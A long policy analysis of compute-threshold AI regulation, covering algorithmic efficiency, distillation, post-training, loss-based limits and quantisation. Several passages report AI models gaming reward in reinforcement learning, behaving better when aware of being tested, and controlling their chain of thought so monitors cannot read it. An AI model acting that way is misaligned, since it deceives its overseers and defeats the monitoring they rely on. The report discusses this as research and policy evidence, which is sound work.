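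There are also reasons not to suppress decentralised training. Its supporters hope that jointly owned models will limit the power of a few companies, and the methods could let hospitals or carmakers contribute to a model without handing over their private data. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether the trend is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve in the meantime.

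Mueller's objection is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized models, and weak for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI similarly says that decentralised projects limit which models a regulator can reach through large data centres. That limit was about 5×10^23 operations in early 2026 and is rising.

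## Algorithmic efficiency and fixed compute thresholds

Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the computation it needs, but better algorithms do. A developer who needs 10^26 operations to reach some capability this year may need a third or a sixth of that next year, while a threshold written into law stays the same. How long a threshold remains useful depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the highest published estimate of that rate is almost thirty times the lowest.

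### How researchers measure the gain

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers measure changes in it by comparing the compute used to train models from two generations that perform equally well. They judge performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text, or by test scores. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because most estimates also include the effect of better training data.

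According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate based on loss. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from 2024 work.

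Test scores are harder to use over long periods, because a test that separates this year's models is usually too easy for next year's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Models that had taken both an older and a newer test linked the two. The researchers then related each model's capability score, S, to its training compute, F:

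S = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, so that only compute varied. Three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

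exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this figure is 1 to 50, largely because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute raises scores less, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

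They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. It estimates the efficiency gain at 2.1 times a year and attributes 88% of the total (measured in logarithms) to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gains a larger advantage over older designs as compute increases. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in methods may come from developers using known methods at larger scale. If so, a developer with little compute would gain much less than the average rate implies.

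Estimates of efficiency gains are highest for developers who are catching up. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, the estimated yearly gain rose from 6 times to about 9 times, with a range of 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to 60 times. The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's (2025) work on how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing capability. The later developer knows that the goal is achievable, can copy methods that worked, and can often train on a stronger model's outputs.

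No clean estimate exists for 2026, but there are signs that progress has sped up. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Its chart plots loss against release date, so the faster fall could come from larger training runs as well as better methods. Growth in general capability scores did not speed up as much, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

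### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

If efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year, and a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start, which is 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Source of the estimate | g | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days | Time for a tenfold fall |
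|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 2.3×10^25 | 7,400 | 37 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,600 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2.8×10^24 | 900 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 1.2×10^24 | 400 | 13 months |
| Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 60 | 2.8×10^22 | 9 | 7 months |

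The formula applies to every rule that depends on an amount of compute, not only training thresholds. The American rule on rented computing power requires a licence above about 760 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, a capability that takes 32,500 H100s today would fit under that limit in 25 months. If efficiency triples each year, it would take 41 months.

The 10^26 threshold dates from President Biden's order of October 2023, so it was more than three years old in December 2026. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, matching what 10^26 operations could have achieved in October 2023 would take about 3×10^24 operations in December 2026, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would take 3.4×10^23, less than the participants in Covenant-72B pooled over the internet.

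The formula also underestimates the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which was almost three years older and had taken about 8.4×10^23 operations. With a threefold efficiency gain each year, Covenant AI should have needed about a twentieth of that compute, but it used more than half. The formula describes what the best available methods allow, and many developers don't have them. Covenant AI probably lacked the best data and methods of the leading developers.

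### Who benefits from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including those with the largest budgets, gets a better model from the same budget.

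Suppose one company can spend 10^26 operations on a training run and another can spend 10^24, and the algorithmic efficiency of both improves sixfold each year. The smaller company matches the larger one's current model after about 31 months. By then, the larger company's 10^26 operations achieve what would originally have taken 10^28, so the smaller company remains just as far behind the newest model.

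Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They argue that governments should examine those developers' models closely and use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences. That time may be short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. They keep up partly by distilling American models and partly by reusing efficiency gains that American companies have already shown to work.

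### Too many models and the wrong ones

Training budgets are also growing, which pushes more models over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Notable models include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
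|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The forecast first projects the size of the largest training run, which grows 4.6 times a year in the median scenario. It then assumes that other models roughly follow the historical pattern, with a few near that size and many far below it. As the largest run grows, the 10^26 threshold falls further below it and more models exceed the threshold. The count rises even in the conservative scenario, in which investment stops growing once the clusters then under construction are finished.

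A regulator would probably face more models than Epoch AI counts, because Epoch AI treats a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model and leaves out unannounced models. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, and considered only 156 of them notable.

The models above the threshold are not always the most capable ones, so their larger number is more than an administrative burden. Suppose two developers each train a model in 2028. One spends 2×10^26 operations using methods that are two years out of date, and the other spends 5×10^25 using current methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the first run is equivalent to about 2.2×10^25 operations with current methods, less than half of the second. If efficiency increases sixfold each year, the first run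 is equivalent to about a ninth of the second. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the weaker model but not the stronger one.

Experts give opposite advice on which way to move a threshold because they have different aims. Epoch AI says regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, while Barnett says they must lower it once dangerous models can be trained below it. A regulator who wants to follow the largest few developers has to raise the threshold as fast as their training runs grow, but one who wants to catch a particular dangerous capability has to lower it as fast as efficiency improves. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both aims. With runs growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a threshold of 10^26 would after two years have to be 2.5×10^27 for the first aim and 1.1×10^25 for the second.

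### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's publication of its losses by publishing the same kind of data for every generation of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed in the essay that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day and said outsiders generally overestimated the compute.

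The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by McCandlish. It is therefore comparable with the American state thresholds, which also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic said only "most" and did not give a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26.

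Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, a company can release a Claude model that is among the best in the world without crossing the compute threshold that defines a frontier model. A developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 would have no duties under these definitions, however capable the models were. Kaplan thinks this could become normal. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research, 机器之心 reports.

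Efficiency gains weaken the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP less for now, because a model could use much less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed it. The European Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

The disclosure also makes the forecasts of model counts less reliable. Epoch AI based its forecast on public estimates of training compute, which were too high for at least Anthropic's models. If other leading developers have made similar gains, there may be fewer than 30 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2027. The threshold would then produce less paperwork than Epoch AI expected but miss more of the important models.

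Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, and much of this never counts towards any one model's total. A company's stock of chips may therefore remain a reasonable guide to its research capacity, even if the size of its largest training run is a poor measure of how capable its best model is.

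### The argument over lowering the threshold

Anthropic supported California's law and its 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

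David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. On 30 November, he argued that it is about a hundred times too low, because leading models use about 10^27 operations, and that it would burden smaller developers to the advantage of richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October, he had written that a draft bill from Anthropic with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

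Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakened the comparison with leading models. If some of those models use less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. The worry about smaller companies is better founded. A run of 10^25 operations takes 3,250 H100s for 90 days, or about seven million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will probably fall. But legislators can deal with this separately. California and New York already apply their heavier duties only to companies above a certain annual revenue, and a similar test would exempt most start-ups from the costliest duties at any compute threshold.

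Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not work for long either. It would offset 25 months of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 15 months if it grows sixfold, and 38 months have already passed since the American government first chose 10^26. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's policy advisers that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, and concluded that the law should make definitions quick and easy to update. California's yearly review, which starts in 2027, is a step in that direction, although the review produces a report and does not itself change the threshold.

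### A first filter or a poor proxy

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators who set a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If she is right, updating the threshold more often would not help much, because nobody knows what it should be.

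Heim and Koessler propose training compute as a first filter and do not claim that it measures risk. Such a filter fails seriously when a dangerous model stays below it. Their answer to this problem relies partly on the performance effect. If the largest training runs produce new dangers first, a filter set near the compute used by those runs will catch the dangers when they first appear.

Anthropic's disclosure counts against that answer, because the filter now misses some of the models that advance the frontier. It is strong evidence for Hooker's position on a 10^26 threshold, but it does not show that a 10^25 threshold would fail today. Training compute is also still known early and easy for an outsider to check.

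The main alternatives lack those advantages. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss follows capability more closely than compute does. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the numbers are not comparable between companies. Kaplan adds that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how training winds down.

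Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they require access to the developer, and a regulator still has to decide which developers to examine. Regulators can use compute to help decide, as long as low compute does not automatically exempt a company whose models perform as well as the best.

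### Where lowering the threshold stops working

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a system much stricter than any now in force. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. The aim is to keep the option of stopping AI development if it becomes too dangerous.

Better algorithms weaken this system in two ways. If a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. As the compute needed falls further, the training run also fits on a cluster too small to be monitored, and governments have to monitor smaller clusters. If training a model to a given capability takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days today, then in four years it would take about 400 H100s for the same period if algorithmic efficiency triples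 each year, and about 25 if it grows sixfold each year. Inspectors would then have to watch university laboratories and ordinary companies as well as the largest data centres.

Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would fit into 90 days on one H100, rather than a consumer card, in about nine and a half years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, this would take just under six years. Both estimates are probably too short if efficiency gains depend on scale, because smaller runs would save less. They could be too long if AI systems take over much of the research.

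Governments could slow algorithmic progress only by restricting the research itself, and Barnett thinks they would need to do so to hold back AI for more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so officials could track them and interview them regularly. That would not work if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or if AI systems could do the research instead. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

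Limits on compute would do little to stop such research. In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, requirements doubled each year, so a limit might affect future work more than it would have affected past work.

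Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough, but the most important breakthrough, the transformer, also needed little hardware. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced it, trained its models on one machine with eight GPUs. The transformer's advantage grew as others used it at larger scale. Counting chips therefore gives almost no warning that someone has invented a new method, though it can show who is able to use one in a very large training run.

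Barnett acknowledges that this kind of monitoring matters less for systems based on legal liability or on companies' own reports. All the threshold laws now in force are systems of this kind. They lose coverage gradually as more capable models fall below the threshold, and legislators have time to lower it or add other criteria. A ban has much less room for error, since a single dangerous model trained below the threshold could defeat its purpose.

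## Capability added after the main training run

A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, which is usually the largest stage of training. Developers then improve it through post-training, which covers everything after that stage. Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that rules for frontier AI assumed capability came from scaling up pretraining. Post-training weakens that assumption, and some of it is hard for outsiders to recognize as training.

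### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. The formula 6 × P × D still applies, but D is small. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens takes about 2.2×10^20 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of its original training compute.

Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own examples:

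1. The model receives a problem, such as a mathematics exercise or a fault in a program, and writes many attempts at it.
2. A checker scores each attempt. It may be an answer key, a program that runs the code, or another model.
3. The developer's training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The adjusted model starts on the next batch of problems.

For a model with P parameters, writing a token takes about 2 × P operations, and learning from it takes about 6 × P, as in pretraining. If the model learned from every token it wrote, writing the attempts would take a quarter of the compute. In practice, developers discard many attempts, because the model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 had a four-to-one split between writing attempts and training on them, which is the ratio expected if a model learns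 from one token in twelve, since 12 × 2 is four times 6.

When a model generates attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, the workload looks to a cloud provider much like answering customers' questions. The chips don't have to work in step, so the pulses in power and network traffic that reveal pretraining are weak or absent. The load may be steadier than that of a public chatbot, which drops at night, but many lawful businesses also run models around the clock. Chips that are poor at pretraining can also do this work, so counting only "training chips" would miss part of a country's capacity for reinforcement learning.

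Estimating operations from chip-hours is also less accurate here, because a chip generating tokens spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If a regulator assumes 40% utilisation and the chips achieve 10%, the estimate will be four times too high.

Developers turned to reinforcement learning partly because they were short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that pretraining a model with 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI needed the rest for experiments and for its users. Post-training at first improved models with less compute, but for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, reinforcement learning probably took nearly as much compute as pretraining.

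Outsiders rarely learn how a company divides its compute between these stages. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it allocates compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce answers collected from a strong model, the teacher. The developer pays for the answers and the student's training, but not for the discoveries that made the teacher good.

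Take a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and took 10^26 operations to train. It writes a trillion tokens of answers, and a student with 30 billion parameters learns from them once:

Writing the answers: 2 × 200×10^9 × 10^12 = 4×10^23 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × 30×10^9 × 10^12 = 1.8×10^23 FLOP

Together they total 5.8×10^23 operations, about 1/170 of the teacher's training compute. The student will probably be weaker than the teacher, but it may be much better than other models trained with so little compute.

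The cost is also modest. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *What I learned this week*, suggested that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what a frontier model can do. At $25 per million tokens, the price of one Anthropic model, they would cost $25 million. Dwarkesh admits the token count is a guess, so this figure mainly indicates scale. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

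Companies that build products on another developer's model can learn from it less directly. Dwarkesh gives the example of a coding tool whose user goes back and forth with the underlying model ten times before accepting a change. The tool's maker can then train its own model to produce the accepted version straight away. The rejected versions were generated on the other developer's chips, and that developer's records show only a customer using the service.

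Distillation is only one way for a follower to catch up. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, for what Chinese developers gain by staying close behind American ones. They can distil models, buy the same specialised datasets and reinforcement learning practice problems at a lower price, read about promising techniques, or hear about them from other researchers, none of which adds to the count of operations.

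### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

If compute is a poor measure of capability, regulators could measure something closer to the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for pretraining loss on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a test text the model was not trained on, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

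Such small differences have accompanied large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones. Each limit he proposes would hold until developers reach a set milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

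In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued, using OpenAI's own models as evidence, that a limit based on it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below, from 机器之心's report of that reply, compare the losses of OpenAI's models with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
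|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, Anthropic added so many private tests that its scores cannot be compared with the public ones.

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's scores also rose without a change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data, but they score 130, 133 and 140.5. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper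 bound.

The comparison is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had already conceded the main point by listing reasoning as an advance that perplexity misses, and he proposed using other measurements as well. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain. This is plausible, but comparing these four models cannot separate its effect from those of the other two changes. Not every ability improved faster. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly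 because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

Kaplan's figures also don't include how much compute OpenAI used for post-training. A threshold that counts all reinforcement learning compute would detect o3's gain if it took a lot of compute, but if it took little, the threshold would miss it just as a loss limit would.

Pretraining still matters. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. Then the loss began to fall quickly. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4. A regulator who had stopped measuring pretraining in 2025 would have missed the next large change.

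### Which kind of training to slow down

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would encourage developers to take a smaller pretrained model and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of problems with automatic scoring), and a mistake in one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

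As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models did better, but four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason.

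Pachocki fears the opposite danger, that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan acknowledges that this is happening. Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its chain of thought better than earlier models could, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan replies that monitor models can grow stronger too. Neither company has published evidence showing which risk is larger, and the choice of measure depends on it. As its own first step, Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports.

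The practical problems with comparing losses between companies are easier to solve. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, split into the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte of text in future, so that models using different tokens could be compared. Cheating is harder to prevent with loss than with a capability score, because a developer can lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

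### How the law counts post-training

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay under the 10^26-operation threshold by relabeling part of its training. The law does not specify whether "reinforcement learning" includes generating the attempts a model learns from, as well as the learning itself. Including both is the more natural reading, because the method doesn't work without the attempts. For a model trained like INTELLECT-2, the two readings would give counts that differ fivefold.

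The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Its recitals define cumulative compute as the computation used in activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning fit that description, so the compute used to write them should count.

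Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its documentation duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models.

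The European and Californian rules treat modified open-weight models differently, as two examples show. In the first, a company applies 1.5×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. In the second, a company applies 2×10^25 operations to a hypothetical open-weight model that took 9×10^25 operations to train.

| | DeepSeek-V3, modified | Larger model, modified |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.3×10^24 | 9×10^25 |
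| Modification | 1.5×10^24 | 2×10^25 |
| Modification as a share of the original | 45% | 22% |
| Total | 4.8×10^24 | 1.1×10^26 |
| European Union | Modifier becomes a provider; total is below the systemic-risk threshold | Modifier stays below one third and does not become a provider |
| California | Below the threshold | Above the threshold, but the modifier may not count as a frontier developer |

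The European rule covers the smaller modification but not one thirteen times larger, because it measures the change relative to the original. The threshold is still high. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a company would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens to use a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, close to the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The substitute figures can also produce odd results. If DeepSeek had kept its training compute secret and outsiders could not estimate it, the limit for modifying V3 would fall from 1.1×10^24 operations to 3.3×10^22.

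In California, the larger model passes 10^26 operations only if the two companies' computing power is added together. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. On that wording, neither the original developer, with 9×10^25 operations, nor the modifier, with 2×10^25, is a frontier developer. The law could also be read to make the modifier a frontier developer, because the count for a frontier model includes the original run as well as modifications to a preceding model. Even then, the heavier duties would apply only if the modifier had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

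### Whose compute is the teacher's?

These rules can leave out most of the computation behind a distilled model. In the earlier example, the European count for the student would be 5.8×10^23 operations if it includes generating the teacher's answers. California's law mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the count there might be only 1.8×10^23. Neither figure includes the 10^26 operations used to train the teacher. The AI Act's examples of what counts include generating synthetic data, but not training the model that generates it.

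It is reasonable to leave out the teacher's training compute, because one teacher can supply data for hundreds of students, and adding its full compute to each would classify many small, harmless models as frontier models. But a student can then have abilities that its counted compute would never have produced alone.

The one-third rule does not help when a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, because this leaves the teacher unchanged. The developer has modified another company's model only if the student started from that company's weights.

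If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer may be unable to calculate even the part that European law seems to include. The developer knows how many tokens it bought, but not how many parameters the teacher used to generate each one, which the seller normally keeps secret. A guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three, far outside the Commission's 30% margin. The seller could calculate the figure exactly, but these counting rules don't require it to tell the customer, and it may not know that the customer is training a model.

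The same uncertainty affects reinforcement learning when another company's model scores the attempts. This scoring improves the model being trained, but it produces scores rather than training text, and the AI Act's examples do not include it.

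## Quantised models and inference on modest hardware

The compute thresholds cover training but not inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. People may use a model for years after its training ends. This gap mattered less when running a leading model took many expensive chips. Quantisation, which stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, now lets a single server or even a gaming computer run capable models. Such machines are too small and too common for regulators to count.

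### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode, and Huawei designed one of its two Ascend 950 chips for each. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model generates one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each token. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that decode in Qwen3, an Alibaba model, needs about 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

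Take a model with 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights fill 60 GB, and writing one token takes about 6×10^10 operations. Huawei's Ascend 910C can perform about 790 trillion operations per second, enough for 13,000 tokens. But it can read only 3.2 TB per second from memory:

3,200 GB per second ÷ 60 GB per token ≈ 53 tokens per second

With one user, the chip therefore uses about 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity. If it serves many users together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. If the group is large enough, arithmetic can become the limit in decode too, according to *SPAD* (2025).

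The chip must also store the key-value cache, a set of intermediate results for every token so far. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at each step. But each user has a separate cache, so serving users together does not reduce the time the chip spends reading caches, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### How quantisation works

Developers have usually published weights as 16-bit numbers. The simplest way to quantise them has four steps:

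1. The software divides the weights into small blocks, for example of 32.
2. It takes the largest weight in a block, ignoring its sign, and divides it by the largest whole number the format can hold, which is 7 for 4 bits and 127 for 8 bits. The result is the block's scale factor.
3. It divides every weight in the block by the scale factor and rounds to the nearest whole number.
4. It stores the whole numbers and the scale factor. During inference, multiplying them gives back an approximation of each weight.

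Suppose a block of weights contains 0.42, 0.19, −0.07 and −0.35. At 4 bits the scale factor is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06, and the stored numbers are 7, 3, −1 and −6. Multiplying these by 0.06 gives 0.42, 0.18, −0.06 and −0.36. Rounding changes a weight by at most half the scale factor, which is 0.03 here and about 0.002 at 8 bits.

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the first weight were 4.2, the scale factor would be 0.6, and both 0.19 and −0.07 would round to zero. Smaller blocks confine this error to fewer weights but require more scale factors. A 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model takes slightly more than half a byte per parameter. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes.

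Developers can also prepare a model for low precision through quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding errors during training so that the model learns to work despite them. Earlier attempts with reasoning models were often unstable when the weights, intermediate values and cache all used 4-bit precision. *ReQAT* (2026) describes a version of the method that recovers full-precision accuracy on reasoning tasks.

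Some models use low precision from the start. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training V3 in 8 bits. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit floating-point format. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) points out that a laptop can therefore run the same weights as a data centre.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

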